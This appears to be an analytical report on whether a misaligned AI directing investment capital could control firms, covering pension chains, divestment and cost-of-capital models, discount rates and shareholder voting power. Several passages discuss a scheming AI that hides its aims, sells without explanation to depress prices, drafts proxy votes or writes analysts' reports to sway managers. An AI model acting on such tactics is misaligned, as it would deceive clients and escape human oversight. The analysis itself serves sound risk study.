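# Would Control of Investment Capital Give a Misaligned AI Power over Firms?

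## The argument that controlling capital means controlling companies

Investment capital is money that people and institutions put into companies in the hope of a return, mostly by buying shares or making loans. Pension funds, insurers and households hand much of their money to professional managers, who increasingly use AI systems to help them choose companies. Some writers on AI risk worry that if an AI system decided where enough of this money went, it might be able to steer companies, and through them a large part of the economy.

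The danger comes from a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its operators did not intend and would not accept. Such a system would gain influence in the narrow sense of being able to make a company do something it would not otherwise have done. For example, an investor who buys shares in a company that was going to build a data centre anyway has no influence over that decision.

Investors can influence a company's decisions in three ways. The first is through its share price. Investors trade existing shares and bonds with each other in the secondary market, so the company receives no money from these trades. But the trades move prices, which changes the company's cost of capital, the return investors require for holding its shares and debt. Managers who track that cost may then change their discount rate (or hurdle rate), the minimum return they require from a project, and this affects which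 projects go ahead. Economists often measure changes in these rates in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

An investor can also influence a company by voting its shares. A holding large enough to matter in a vote, usually 5 per cent or more, is called a block. Even a big block gives an investor little influence in a controlled company, where one person or group holds a majority of the votes. The remaining way to influence a company is to withhold new funding. A company raises cash by selling new shares or debt in the primary market, so an investor who refuses to buy may leave it short of money.

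### From a pension contribution to a company

Suppose a worker in Britain pays £200 a month into a workplace pension whose size depends on how the investments do. The worker bears the risk but has very little say in what happens to the money after that.

The pension scheme is the asset owner, meaning that the money belongs to it. Insurers and households can be asset owners too. The scheme's trustees usually appoint an allocator, the person, firm or AI system that decides what a pool of money buys and sells, instead of choosing companies themselves. The written terms of the appointment are called the mandate. It normally names a benchmark, an index the trustees use to judge the allocator's returns and risk. It may also cap the tracking error, the yearly standard deviation of the difference between the portfolio's return and the benchmark's. With a tracking error of 1 per cent, the portfolio's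 return is within about one percentage point of the benchmark's in roughly two years out of three, if the differences average out near zero. Some allocators also invest borrowed money alongside their clients', which gives lenders some power over them too.

The Taskforce on Pension Scheme Voting Implementation (2021), set up by the UK pensions minister, described a common arrangement in which a pension scheme does not own the shares bought with its money. The scheme signs a contract with an insurer, the insurer buys units in a pooled fund that combines many clients' money, and the fund manager buys the shares. The scheme owns neither the units nor the shares, only rights under its contract, and some trustees who asked about voting learned that they had no votes. A custodian, the firm that keeps the shares safe, typically casts the votes of all the manager's funds as one block, so the company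 sees one very large shareholder under the custodian's name.

Most of the £200 probably never reaches a company either, since the fund will mainly buy existing shares from other investors. But the power to buy, sell and vote has passed along the chain, and the fund manager now holds nearly all of it.

Some asset owners want to take voting decisions back from fund managers. Under pass-through voting, clients of a pooled fund choose how the manager votes their portion of its shares. For *Pass-through voting*, Gosling and Gomtsyan (2026) interviewed people at 33 organisations in the UK investment chain. They found that take-up was at an early stage and had very little effect on the results of votes.

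The trustees still have one strong power: they can fire the allocator. In February 2025 The People's Pension, a large British scheme, appointed two new managers for £28 billion of a portfolio of just over £32 billion. State Street, an American firm, had run the whole portfolio until then and kept nearly £5 billion, according to ESG Dive, a trade news site. The largest part of the move, about £20 billion of shares, went to the French firm Amundi because the trustees wanted a manager closer to their own views on climate and similar issues, according to the scheme's entry for an award from the PRI, a network of investors that promotes responsible investment. The *UK Stewardship Code 2026*, a voluntary code from the FRC, Britain's corporate governance regulator, has a separate principle for choosing and overseeing outside managers.

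### What job the AI has

An AI system could enter this chain at several points. The most obvious is where capital is allocated, and much depends on what the AI does there.

An AI system might only supply forecasts, such as next year's profits for two thousand companies. A person then weighs them against other forecasts and decides what to invest in. A misaligned system could skew its forecasts, though anyone can compare them with what later happened.

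An AI may recommend trades that a person has to approve. That person is still formally the allocator, but their approval protects against bad trades only to the extent that they can spot them. Someone who receives 400 sensible proposals a day and has never regretted accepting one will probably stop reading them closely.

The AI may instead decide trades without approval, within limits that people set beforehand. It is fully the allocator only in this role. How much money AI systems direct today depends heavily on which of these jobs one counts.

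An AI that picks shares does not necessarily vote them, so voting needs to be considered separately. Automation has already reduced human judgement in voting, even without advanced AI. Gosling and Gomtsyan point out that when a fund automatically applies a ready-made voting policy, the manager exercises little or no oversight of individual votes.

### Four premises

The argument from capital to control needs all of the following to be true:

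1. AI systems will direct a large share of investment capital.
2. Their aims may differ from those of their clients.
3. Where capital goes changes what companies do.
4. Nobody corrects the difference in time.

Writers on AI risk have mostly worked on the claim about aims. The claim that capital changes companies belongs to financial economics, and the next three sections test it for share trading, votes and new funding. Whether anyone corrects a wayward allocator depends on mandates and benchmarks, on clients and lenders who can withdraw their money, and on rival investors who can trade against it. Each of these has its own section. The section on funds that rely on the same AI models covers how AI systems have behaved with money, which bears on their aims, and whether many small portfolios could add up to one large one. The report then considers how large a share would be enough.

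### The case for worry without a scheming AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument that people will hand over economic decisions and then fail to take them back. It starts from the observation that economies serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60 per cent for over a century. If AI systems do the work instead, workers no longer receive most of the income, and people lose much of their influence over what the economy produces.

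As a separate change, Kulveit and colleagues expect businesses to give AI systems more of the decisions about investments, hiring and suppliers, because the systems will eventually decide better and faster, and a firm that insists on strict human oversight will fall behind one that doesn't. They think close supervision may fail anyway, because the work will be too fast, too large and too complicated for people to follow. In their milder outcome, people stay rich while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. In the harsher one, financial markets move too quickly for people to take part, and AI systems outbid people for land and energy.

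In this account, the drift can happen without any AI plotting it, even while every system follows its own instructions. The damage comes from competition and from the many people who each have a good reason to delegate a little more.

Kulveit and colleagues say very little, though, about how investment decisions change companies. They include trading algorithms in a list of things that people have already delegated, alongside product recommendations and logistics. They offer almost no defence of the step from "AI makes the investment decisions" to "the economy goes where AI sends it", which needs one because so much investing consists of trading existing shares. They propose remedies that include limits on AI ownership of assets and on AI participation in markets, but expect these to be stopgaps, because firms will work harder to get round a rule the more profit it costs them.

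In the other version of the worry, one AI system, or many copies of it, pursues a hidden aim and deceives people about it, which AI safety researchers call scheming. Such a system might, for example, want more computing capacity in the world, and might buy, lend and vote to that end while writing ordinary investment memos. *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares the two versions and gives a financial example of the one without deceit. In that example, a firm's AI traders beat human traders and its competitors copy it. Later, corporate boards that go against their AIs' advice see their share prices collapse, because the AIs had the better strategy.

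An AI that maximises returns exactly as its client asked is not misaligned in the sense used here, whatever economy it helps bring about. The case of an AI with a hidden aim is therefore a more direct test of whether capital would give a misaligned AI power over firms. The gradual story still matters because it explains why people would hand over the money and why they might struggle to get it back.

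### Whether delegation is harmful in itself

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025, gives the main reply. It objects to treating every handover to AI as a loss, because people are selfish and often incompetent, an aligned AI could do better, and refusing to hand over to it could be a grave mistake. It argues that people will still own the capital even when their labour is worth nothing, and that AI systems can invest it for them much as venture capitalists do now. It argues that this would fail only if the AI were badly misaligned, and that the more likely bad outcome is a small number of human owners ending up with most of the wealth. It also expects a slow problem to be easier to handle, because people will understand it better as it unfolds and can respond then with AI's help.

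In the comments, one co-author replied that income can arrive in a person's name without giving that person any say, and gave the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kings once spent this revenue themselves, but now it is only collected in their name. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their powers through imperceptible drift, and pointed to the execution of Charles I. A defender of the paper also noted that most Americans and Canadians at the time had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The response was that this was true, but that such rules would shut out AI systems at least as firmly as people.

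The critic's account of ownership seems only to describe the present, but it is convincing, because competition does not force people to give AI systems property. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on companies through which AI agents could act, adds that a human owner has little reason to let such a company's assets serve the AI's private goal. But the British pension scheme with no votes shows how widely ownership and control can be separated, even when everyone involved is human.

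The claim that delegation is harmful only under misalignment also leaves the question about firms open, because that question already assumes a misaligned AI. The remaining dispute is whether people could correct it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people delegate all the time while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules, and that permanent disempowerment requires losing those ways as well. Clients who can fire their allocator still have them, but they have no reason to fire it if their fund earns the market return while quietly favouring the companies its AI prefers. Clients find it hard to see how even human managers make decisions. In the Taskforce on Pension Scheme Voting Implementation's consultation, 72 per cent of fund managers had internal voting policies that they did not share with clients.

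*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a follow-up supporting the paper, grants that clients' own AI systems would help somewhat with checking, but objects that companies and states would buy stronger ones and coordinate them better. A saver would be using a cheap assistant to audit a fund manager's expensive one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) likewise argues that human control depends on shared means of verifying AI work and on putting a price on liability, and that without these, markets drift towards high measured activity with little human control. Both arguments are predictions, with no investment data to support them. They make it plausible that correction would come late for a tilt that causes clients no measurable loss, but they are much weaker for a tilt that loses money.

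### Sustainable investing as a test case

Nobody has yet documented an AI system steering companies through its portfolio at scale, so most of the evidence has to come from human investors. The best available comparison is sustainable investing, in which investors pursue environmental or social aims alongside returns. Sustainable investors have managed large sums for years and have tried all three routes: selling shares in companies they disapproved of, voting against management, and offering new money on special terms. If investors with large sums and an extra aim can change companies, the effects should be visible in sustainable investing.

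Clients and allocators have also disagreed in practice. Gosling and Gomtsyan report that as large American managers scaled back their sustainability commitments, UK pension funds increasingly disagreed with them over how to vote. One UK fund, The People's Pension, moved most of its money to other managers.

In that episode, the trustees had stated what they wanted and could see that State Street's approach differed. Sustainable investors announce their aims, so clients can consent or leave and opponents can organise, as politicians did when they attacked American managers over their votes. A misaligned AI that hid its aims, however, might avoid these reactions, and so could achieve more than the record of sustainable investing suggests.

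Secrecy would also hinder the AI, however. A company has to know what investors want before it can change to please them, as it does when it cuts emissions for investors who want lower emissions. A secretive AI would therefore have to give up open demands or disguise them as ordinary financial advice. Many sustainable investors also have aims that are partly financial. A good proportion of UK asset owners regard climate change as a threat to the whole economy and therefore to the returns that pay pensions, which makes their aims easier to defend to clients than an AI's private goal would be.

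## Buying and selling shares: the effect on a company's cost of capital

Sustainable investors' best-known tactic is divestment, or selling the shares of companies they disapprove of. A misaligned AI running a large portfolio could likewise sell shares in companies it wanted to shrink and buy shares in those it wanted to grow, and each trade would look like ordinary portfolio management.

Buying or selling a company's shares affects the company only through its share price. Suppose a company pays £5 a share every year and nobody expects that to change. At a share price of £100, shareholders earn 5 per cent. A large allocator then sells its holding and has to accept £80 a share to find enough buyers. The new shareholders still receive £5 a year, which is 6.25 per cent of what they paid, so the return that shareholders require has risen. If the managers raise their discount rate from 5 to 6.25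 per cent to match, they will no longer build a factory that would return 5.5 per cent.

Any of these steps can fail. Other investors might be willing to buy at £99.90. The managers might not notice that their capital has become more expensive, or might notice and leave the discount rate unchanged. And a company that pays for its factories out of profits doesn't have to sell shares at the lower price, so the change affects it only if its managers choose to respond.

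### How far the price has to fall

In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, the finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen calculate how large the effect should be in theory. Their model starts with investors who all like high returns, dislike risk and hold the same mix of every share on the market. Some then refuse to hold shares in a targeted group of companies, and the rest must hold those shares instead, because somebody has to own them.

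Let g be the share of wealth owned by investors who refuse to hold the targeted shares. The remaining investors, with 1 − g of the wealth, each increase their holdings of those shares by a fraction g/(1 − g). If g is 2 per cent, investors with £98 take on the targeted shares that investors with £2 used to hold, so their holdings of those shares grow by about 2 per cent. The calculation also depends on the targeted group's share of the market, because the targeted shares are only part of each portfolio and the increase is therefore smaller as a fraction of the whole.

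Taking on the extra shares makes a portfolio less balanced, and investors want a higher return for that. But they are also selling other shares to the investors who refused. If the two groups of shares tend to rise and fall together, swapping one for the other hardly changes the risk. The only risk that matters is the part of the targeted shares' movement that the other shares cannot match, which is 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two groups. The market risk premium, the extra return that shares pay over safe assets, shows how much investors charge for risk. If the targeted shares are about as volatile as the whole market, the result is:

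change in cost of capital ≈ market risk premium × targeted share of the market × g/(1 − g) × (1 − r²)

Strictly, this is how much the gap in the cost of capital between targeted and other companies widens.

Berk and van Binsbergen used a risk premium of 6 per cent and the FTSE4Good stock index, which selects companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) grounds. Companies in FTSE's general US index but outside FTSE4Good made up 27 per cent of the market by value, and their correlation with the companies inside it was 0.93. ESG funds held about 2 per cent of mutual fund assets. Multiplying 6 per cent by 27 per cent, by 0.0204 and by 0.135 gives a little under half a basis point. Berk and van Binsbergen report 0.44 basis points, which would raise a company's cost of capital from 8 per cent to 8.0044 per cent.

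The effect grows slowly at first as more investors refuse, and then quickly, because fewer and fewer people are left to hold the shares. With the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives these results:

| Share of wealth that refuses | Rise in the cost of capital (basis points) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 2.4 |
| 33% | 11 |
| 50% | 22 |
| 75% | 66 |
| 82% | 100 |
| 90% | 197 |

To raise a company's cost of capital by one percentage point, investors holding about 82 per cent of wealth would have to refuse to own its shares. Van Binsbergen compared this increase to a dirty company paying one point more interest on a loan than a clean one, and told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, that 85 per cent of the market would have to take part in the boycott.

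The 2 per cent figure is open to dispute. Industry groups that represent sustainable investors have put their share as high as 33 per cent, but even that produces an effect of only about 11 basis points. Defining the targeted group differently also changes little. When Berk and van Binsbergen counted as dirty only the shares that no socially conscious mutual fund held, the group shrank to 18 per cent of the market and the correlation fell to 0.8, but the effect was still only 0.79 basis points.

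Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2024), in *Sustainable Investing*, used a different model with Berk and van Binsbergen's inputs and got almost the same number, 0.49 basis points. They warn against concluding that divestment never works, since the effect rises to 24 basis points if half of investors take part. The formula also leaves out investors who go further than refusing to hold shares and sell borrowed ones to bet that the price will fall. But the same three economists found in an earlier paper, *Green Tilts* (2023), that investors usually cut their holdings in polluting companies without selling everything. In one of their examples, sustainable investors halve these holdings from 40 to 20 per cent of their portfolios. Such investors would need to hold three-quarters of all wealth to open a gap of one percentage point.

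In this model, an AI would have less effect by concentrating on a single company. Suppose a company makes up 0.1 per cent of the market, is twice as volatile as the market and has a correlation of only 0.5 with other shares. If investors with 2 per cent of wealth refused to hold it, its cost of capital would rise by about 0.04 basis points. The effect is small because each remaining investor has to take on very few extra shares, even though the company's shares are poor substitutes for others.

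### The test with a stock index

Berk and van Binsbergen also looked for the effect in share prices. If sustainable investors affect prices, a company's share price should jump when it joins FTSE4Good. They compared the returns of American companies in the quarter they joined or left FTSE4Good, from 2002 to 2021, with those of other companies. They also adjusted for companies joining or leaving the general index at the same time.

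Prices rose by 24 basis points, about a quarter of one per cent, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Dividing this rise by the share's duration converts it into a change in the cost of capital. Duration is roughly the percentage by which a share's price falls when the required return rises by one percentage point. A duration of 30, which is reasonable for shares, gives a fall of 0.8 basis points in the cost of capital. The researchers also found almost no difference in average returns between companies inside and outside the index, although they could not estimate that difference precisely.

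This is weak support for the formula because very little money was involved. The largest fund that tracks the index, run by Vanguard, held $12 billion in 2021, when the American stock market was worth about $50 trillion. The fund therefore owned around 0.03 per cent of each company in the index. Even if buying 1 per cent of a company raised its share price by 2 per cent, the fund's purchases would have moved prices by less than a tenth of one per cent. The test therefore can't show whether the market reacts strongly to trading or barely at all.

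### Investors who cannot take the other side

The investors in Berk and van Binsbergen's model buy whatever others sell as soon as it becomes slightly underpriced, but many real investors can't. A fund whose mandate allows only shares has no bonds it could sell to buy more shares when prices fall, and an index fund buys in fixed proportions whatever the price. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) argues that mandates like these make the stock market respond far more to flows of money than economists had assumed.

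They explain it with a hypothetical fund that owns every share and must hold 80 per cent of its assets in shares and 20 per cent in bonds. It has £80 of shares and £20 of bonds, and a client adds £1. The fund tries to buy shares, but nobody else has any to sell, so its bids only push up the price. The £1 stays on the bond side, which is now worth £21, and the fund returns to its 80/20 split only when its shares are worth £84. An inflow of 1 per cent has therefore raised share prices by 5 per cent.

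To measure this in real markets, Gabaix and Koijen looked for large institutions' trades that were unrelated to what other investors were doing at the time, then checked how the market moved. They estimate that moving $1 from bonds into shares raises the value of the stock market by about $5, with a range of $3 to $8. Most earlier models predict an effect about a hundred times smaller. Hedge funds are poorly placed to trade against such moves because they hold less than 5 per cent of the market and tend to sell in bad times.

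Vayanos (2020), in *Discussion of In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, called the estimates surprisingly large and compared them with the effect of the American central bank's bond purchases. Buying $600 billion of government bonds, about 4.4 per cent of the total, raised their prices by at least 1.5 per cent, or about a third of 1 per cent for each 1 per cent bought. Adjusting for shares' longer duration brings that to about 1 per cent, and shares' greater risk would push it higher, so he didn't think 5 per cent was out of the question. But he found the method too opaque and wanted to see it applied to specific episodes. He also asked which market's value to divide the flows by. The central bank's purchases were a smaller share of all bonds than of government bonds, so dividing by the value of all bonds would make the estimated effect of each 1 per cent bought larger.

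Whatever the right figure is, it applies to the market as a whole. An allocator that sells oil shares and buys software shares moves no money into or out of the stock market, so it doesn't cause this effect. An AI that moved its clients from bonds into shares would cause it, but this would make capital cheaper for all listed companies at once, so it would do little to favour particular ones.

The power to steer a particular company by trading its shares depends on how much their price responds. A single company's share price should respond less than the whole market does, because investors can more easily replace Ford with General Motors than the whole stock market with a bond. Gabaix and Koijen estimate that buying 1 per cent of a company's shares raises their price by about 1 per cent. Chaudhry (2026), discussing *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, gives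 about 2 per cent as the usual estimate now.

That is still far more than Berk and van Binsbergen's model allows. If investors sell 2 per cent of a company and its price falls by 4 per cent and stays there, then with a duration of 30 the return shareholders require rises by about 13 basis points, some thirty times the model's 0.44. By the same arithmetic, investors would have to sell about 15 per cent of the company's shares to raise the required return by one percentage point. Both figures are rough, since nobody has shown that the effect stays proportional to the amount sold, and the overall cost of capital would rise less for a company that also borrows. But 15 per cent is far below the model's 82 per cent.

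Vayanos has since co-written *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* (Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues, 2025), which presents a model where share prices respond more to investors' buying and selling. The model includes index funds that hold every company and don't react to prices. Cheng and colleagues find that green investors affect prices significantly more than earlier calculations suggested, and more still when the most polluting companies are also the most exposed to climate policy. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that most of the fall in excluded companies' share prices comes when investors announce the exclusions, before they have finished selling.

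Researchers dispute the estimates for single shares. Van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2026), in the paper that Chaudhry was discussing, argue that the usual methods are severely biased when the price changes they rely on are lasting or predictable. *Demand Elasticity in Dynamic Asset Pricing* presents a model in which standard methods overstate investors' willingness to trade. Haddad, He and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Inference for Asset Pricing*, point out that comparing shares with one another shows only how readily investors swap similar shares, not what happens when someone sells a whole category. Gabaix and Koijen cite estimates for broad categories, such as small companies, that are as large as their figure for the whole market.

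Much of this argument is about what price movements reveal about investors' willingness to trade, but an allocator trying to push down a company's share price cares mainly about whether the price falls and stays down. *Expectations and Inelastic Markets* (Bastianello, 2026) shows why the two can differ and why investors might be slow to buy after a fall. Theory suggests that a 1 per cent fall in price should make investors want about 25 per cent more of the shares if they ignore what prices might reveal, but only 1.8 per cent more if they treat today's price as the best forecast of tomorrow's.

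Bastianello's result suggests that a misaligned AI could push a company's share price down further by keeping its reasons for selling secret. When a pension fund announces that it is selling an oil company's shares on ethical grounds, other investors learn that the sale doesn't reflect bad news about profits, so they can buy with confidence. If a large allocator sold without explanation, other investors might suspect that it had such news and be less willing to buy. Their suspicion would probably fade as the company went on reporting the same profits.

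### From the cost of capital to the discount rate

A higher cost of capital stops a project only if managers act on it. The textbook rule is to set the discount rate equal to the cost of capital, and economists usually assume that managers follow it. Gormsen and Huber (2025) tested this assumption in *Corporate Discount Rates* by collecting what managers had told investors and analysts on conference calls. They and their research assistants read 74,000 paragraphs from calls held between 2002 and 2021. In early 2014, for example, the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at 9 or 9.5 per cent and the minimum return it required on projects at 15 per cent.

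Intuit was fairly typical of the sample, in which companies put their cost of capital at 8.4 per cent on average and their discount rate at 15.7 per cent. Part of the gap arises because many companies leave head-office costs out of their project forecasts and use a higher discount rate to make up for it. Among companies that included all those costs, the average discount rate was 11.5 per cent, still well above the cost of capital.

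Managers keep track of financial markets. Gormsen and Huber estimate that when the cost of capital in a country rose by one percentage point, companies there raised their own figure by 0.8 to 1 point. For changes specific to one company, the response was around half a point per percentage point. The response to a sell-off by one group of investors may be smaller still. Many companies estimate the return their shareholders require from the interest rate, the market risk premium and how much their shares move with the market. The extra return in Berk and van Binsbergen's formula is in addition to all of these, so a finance department using the standard method could miss it almost entirely.

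The discount rate moves much more slowly. Gormsen and Huber found that changes in a company's cost of capital had no significant effect on its discount rate over periods of up to two years. Over three to four years, a one-point rise in the cost of capital went with a rise of about 0.25 points in the discount rate. Most companies didn't change their discount rate at all. Only 17 per cent had a different rate after two years or less, and about a third did after three to four years. In 2014 the finance chief of Spectra Energy, a pipeline company, told investors that it hadn't cut its hurdle rates by as much as long-term interest rates had fallen.

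The long-run effect is less clear. Gormsen and Huber's summary of their work, *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025), describes the response beyond five years as close to one-to-one, but the accompanying chart shows only about 0.6 points even after twelve years or more. The full paper also estimates 0.6, with a margin of error wide enough to include a one-to-one response. So companies seem to pass on most of a lasting change eventually, but the data can't establish that they pass on all of it. An allocator relying on this effect would have to keep a company's share price down for about a decade.

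Gormsen and Huber found that when a company's discount rate was one percentage point higher, its investment rate over the next year was 0.8 points lower, which is $80 million a year for a company with $10 billion of capital. If investors raised that company's cost of capital by 13 basis points and a quarter of the increase reached its discount rate, it would invest about $2.6 million less. With Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate of 0.44 basis points instead of 13, the reduction would be about $90,000. Gormsen and Huber calculate that company investment is about ten times less sensitive to the cost of capital than a standard model implies, because discount rates adjust so little.

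These results may understate the response to divestment. The cost of capital mostly fell during the years studied, and managers said they kept discount rates steady to avoid wasteful expansion. That is a reason to delay cutting a discount rate, but not to delay raising one. The gap between the discount rate and the cost of capital also grew much less at companies facing strong competition than at companies with market power. A sell-off might therefore affect a small manufacturer with many rivals more quickly than a dominant technology company.

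### Cheaper capital for green companies

The best evidence that investors can change companies' estimates of their own cost of capital comes from the same kind of data. Gormsen, Huber and Oh (2024), in *Climate Capitalists*, compared companies with high and low environmental ratings. Before 2016 the two groups estimated their cost of capital at about the same level. Afterwards, as money flowed into sustainable funds, highly rated companies' estimates were on average about one percentage point lower than those of low-rated ones. By 2023 the gap had reached two percentage points.

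The pattern holds after allowing for size, debt and how much a company's shares move with the market. When Gormsen and colleagues used a statistical procedure to choose the best predictors from a long list, a company's environmental rating after 2016 ranked third. A gap of this size matters, although they cite estimates that a $100 tax on carbon dioxide would be equivalent to a gap of 6 to 10 points. If about 0.6 of a one-point gap reached discount rates in the long run, it would raise or lower investment by nearly $50 million a year at a company with $10 billion of capital.

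They also examined about fifty large energy companies and utilities that reported separate figures for different parts of their business. The companies put the cost of capital of their green divisions about 0.7 percentage points lower than that of their other divisions, and set hurdle rates for them that were 4 points lower. Gormsen and colleagues date both differences from 2016. Hurdle rates show no sign of a gap before then, but the earlier estimate for the cost of capital is too imprecise to rule one out. Renewable power with a long-term contract can also be a safer business than drilling for oil, and textbooks recommend a lower rate for safer projects.

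The gap of one percentage point is more than two hundred times the 0.44 basis points in Berk and van Binsbergen's model, so if sustainable investors caused the gap, the model must be badly wrong. The price estimates for single shares imply an effect closer to the gap. Sustainable funds had nearly $3 trillion by 2023, less than 6 per cent of the value of American shares in 2021. If they had put all of it into American shares and refused every polluting company, and selling each 1 per cent of a company's shares had lowered their price by 2 per cent, polluting companies' cost of equity would have risen by about 40 basis points. Only the much larger estimates for broad categories of shares would bring the rise to a full point. With the same price response, the real funds would have had a smaller effect, because they also held bonds and foreign shares, and many kept some polluting companies.

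Climate policy could explain the gap even if no investor cared about the environment. If investors expect tougher rules on emissions, polluting companies become riskier, and investors will demand a higher return for holding them. Pastor and colleagues show that this risk alone can produce a large gap. They also report estimates, based on share prices and profit forecasts, that put the gap in required returns at between 0.5 and 2.5 percentage points a year. So the managers in *Climate Capitalists* were probably responding to a real difference in required returns, but these estimates also can't separate investors' tastes from their fears about regulation.

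Bonds allow a cleaner comparison. Since 2020 the German government has issued green bonds alongside ordinary ones with the same maturity and interest payments, so the risk is the same and any difference in yield comes from investors' preferences. The green bond has always had the lower yield. Pastor and colleagues' review of American municipal and company bonds finds that green ones yield between zero and 9 basis points less than similar ordinary bonds, a tiny gap compared with one or two percentage points. This gap probably understates how much investors' preferences can affect shares, because two bonds from the same issuer are nearly perfect substitutes, and an investor who doesn't care about the environment will buy whichever is slightly cheaper.

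Gormsen and colleagues leave open whether the gap comes from investors' tastes, risk or managers' own views. The timing fits all three, since governments' concern about the climate and the money in sustainable funds both grew after 2016. Investors' trading probably explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it, given the bond evidence and the modest size of the funds.

If managers' views account for much of the rest, green companies may have lowered their cost-of-capital estimates partly because they had heard for years that investors wanted to fund them. A misaligned AI that kept its aims secret could not create that kind of expectation by trading. It might do so without any capital, by writing the analysts' reports and cost-of-capital estimates that managers read.

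## Shareholder votes and the ways companies are protected from them

Selling a company's shares changes its behaviour slowly, and only if its managers respond to the lower price. Voting can work faster because shareholders elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive. A new board can change a company's plans within months, whatever the share price. A misaligned AI with enough votes could try to fill boards with people who favoured the projects it wanted.

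### What shareholders can decide

Shareholders have binding votes on only a few matters. In Britain and America they elect directors, approve or reject most mergers, and approve changes to the company's constitution. The board decides nearly everything else, including what to build, what to charge, how much to borrow and who runs the company. An AI that controlled shares would therefore not get a vote on whether the company builds a data centre.

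Shareholders can also make proposals. In the United States these are not legally binding, though companies can feel pressure to take them seriously, as Attanayake explains in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (2026). An American director who fails to win a majority in an uncontested election often only has to offer to resign, and the board can refuse the offer. British shareholders have stronger rights. Holders of 5 per cent can make a company call a meeting, a simple majority can remove a director, and three-quarters of the votes cast can normally instruct the board.

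An allocator that wants to change what a company does therefore usually has to replace directors, or make them believe that it could.

An AI that controls investment capital may not control the shareholder votes. Some clients keep their voting rights when they hand over their money. Large fund managers usually give voting to a separate team, which does not take orders from the people who pick shares. Some funds hold no shares and instead use total return swaps, in which a bank pays the fund whatever a share earns in exchange for a fee. The bank often buys the share to cover itself, but the fund gets no vote and the bank has no duty to vote as the fund would like.

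An AI could also control votes without picking or trading any shares, and this probably matters more. *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) puts the assets of BlackRock, the world's largest investment manager, at more than $15 trillion. Much of that is in index funds, whose managers have almost no choice over which shares to hold but can still vote them. An AI system that drafted the voting decisions at such a firm could influence thousands of companies.

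### How much power a block has

A shareholder with 10 per cent of the votes can have much more or much less than 10 per cent of the power, depending on who owns the rest. Economists have two common ways to measure that power.

One is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Imagine that shareholders line up in random order to support a motion, and that it passes as soon as its supporters hold more than half the votes. The Shapley value is the chance that a given shareholder is the one who tips it over. A 10 per cent block does so if the people ahead of it in the line hold between 40 and 50 per cent. If everyone else is tiny, they hold 90 per cent between them and the block is equally likely to stand anywhere in the line, so the chance is 10/90, or 11 per cent. For any block of size w below one half, facing many tiny holders, the formula is:

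power = w/(1 − w)

The other measure comes from Cubbin and Leech (1983), in *The Effect of Shareholding Dispersion on the Degree of Control in British Companies*. They asked how often a block would end up on the winning side if every other shareholder voted by tossing a coin. The coin tosses mostly cancel out when there are many small holders, so even a modest block decides the result. They cancel out much less when a few holders are large. If S is the sum of the other shareholders' squared holdings, the typical size of the gap between their votes for and against is √S, and:

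chance of winning ≈ Φ(w/√S)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a bell-shaped random quantity falls below a given number of standard deviations. If the other shareholders are 900 holders of 0.1 per cent each, √S is 3 per cent, so a 10 per cent block is worth more than three standard deviations and almost always wins. If instead three other investors hold 8 per cent each and 660 hold 0.1 per cent each, √S rises to about 14 per cent and the block wins about 76 per cent of the time.

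The table gives both measures for other block sizes. In the last column, three rivals hold 8 per cent each, and shareholders with 0.1 per cent each own the rest.

| Block | Shapley value, all others tiny | Chance of winning, all others hold 0.1% | Chance of winning, three rivals hold 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 62% | 53% |
| 5% | 5% | 95% | 64% |
| 10% | 11% | over 99% | 76% |
| 20% | 25% | over 99% | 92% |
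| One third | 50% | over 99% | 99% |

A shareholder with no votes would be on the winning side half the time, so a 53 per cent chance of winning reflects barely any power, and a 76 per cent chance reflects less than it seems to. The normal distribution is also only a rough guide when a few shareholders have large stakes. Working through the three rivals' possible votes one by one gives the 10 per cent block a 79 per cent chance instead of 76.

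Both measures assume that everyone votes, that a simple majority decides, and that nobody leans towards either side. Low turnout helps a block. If holders of 30 per cent of the shares don't vote, a 10 per cent block casts 14 per cent of the votes.

The assumption that other shareholders are equally likely to vote either way matters far more, because most shareholders usually support the board. A 10 per cent block can defeat the board only if the board gets less than about 56 per cent of the other votes. If the board gets 80 per cent, as boards often do, the block loses by a wide margin. The coin-toss model fits a close contest between two credible sets of directors, but it greatly overstates the power of a block whose demands other investors find strange.

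Large fund managers already hold blocks of votes large enough to matter. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) calculated in *The Specter of the Giant Three* that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast an average of about 25 per cent of the votes at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If one AI system decided all those votes and every other holder were tiny, its Shapley value would be 33 per cent. However, the three firms do not vote as a bloc, and some of their clients now choose how to vote their own portion.

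### How a tiny fund won three seats at ExxonMobil

An investor with a good enough argument may need hardly any votes of its own. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund, put up four candidates for the board of the oil company ExxonMobil and won three of the twelve seats. It owned about 0.02 per cent of the shares, which gave it no voting power on either measure.

The fund argued that Exxon needed a credible plan for the shift away from fossil fuels (Hunter, *SEC’s Closed Climate Probe Has Lessons for Asset Managers*, 2026). BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each backed some of the fund's candidates (Prentice and Kerber, *US SEC will not pursue charges against climate group*, 2026). The fund also had a strong financial case, because Exxon had lost $22 billion in 2020 and its shares had done badly for years. An investor with no interest in the climate could still have wanted new directors.

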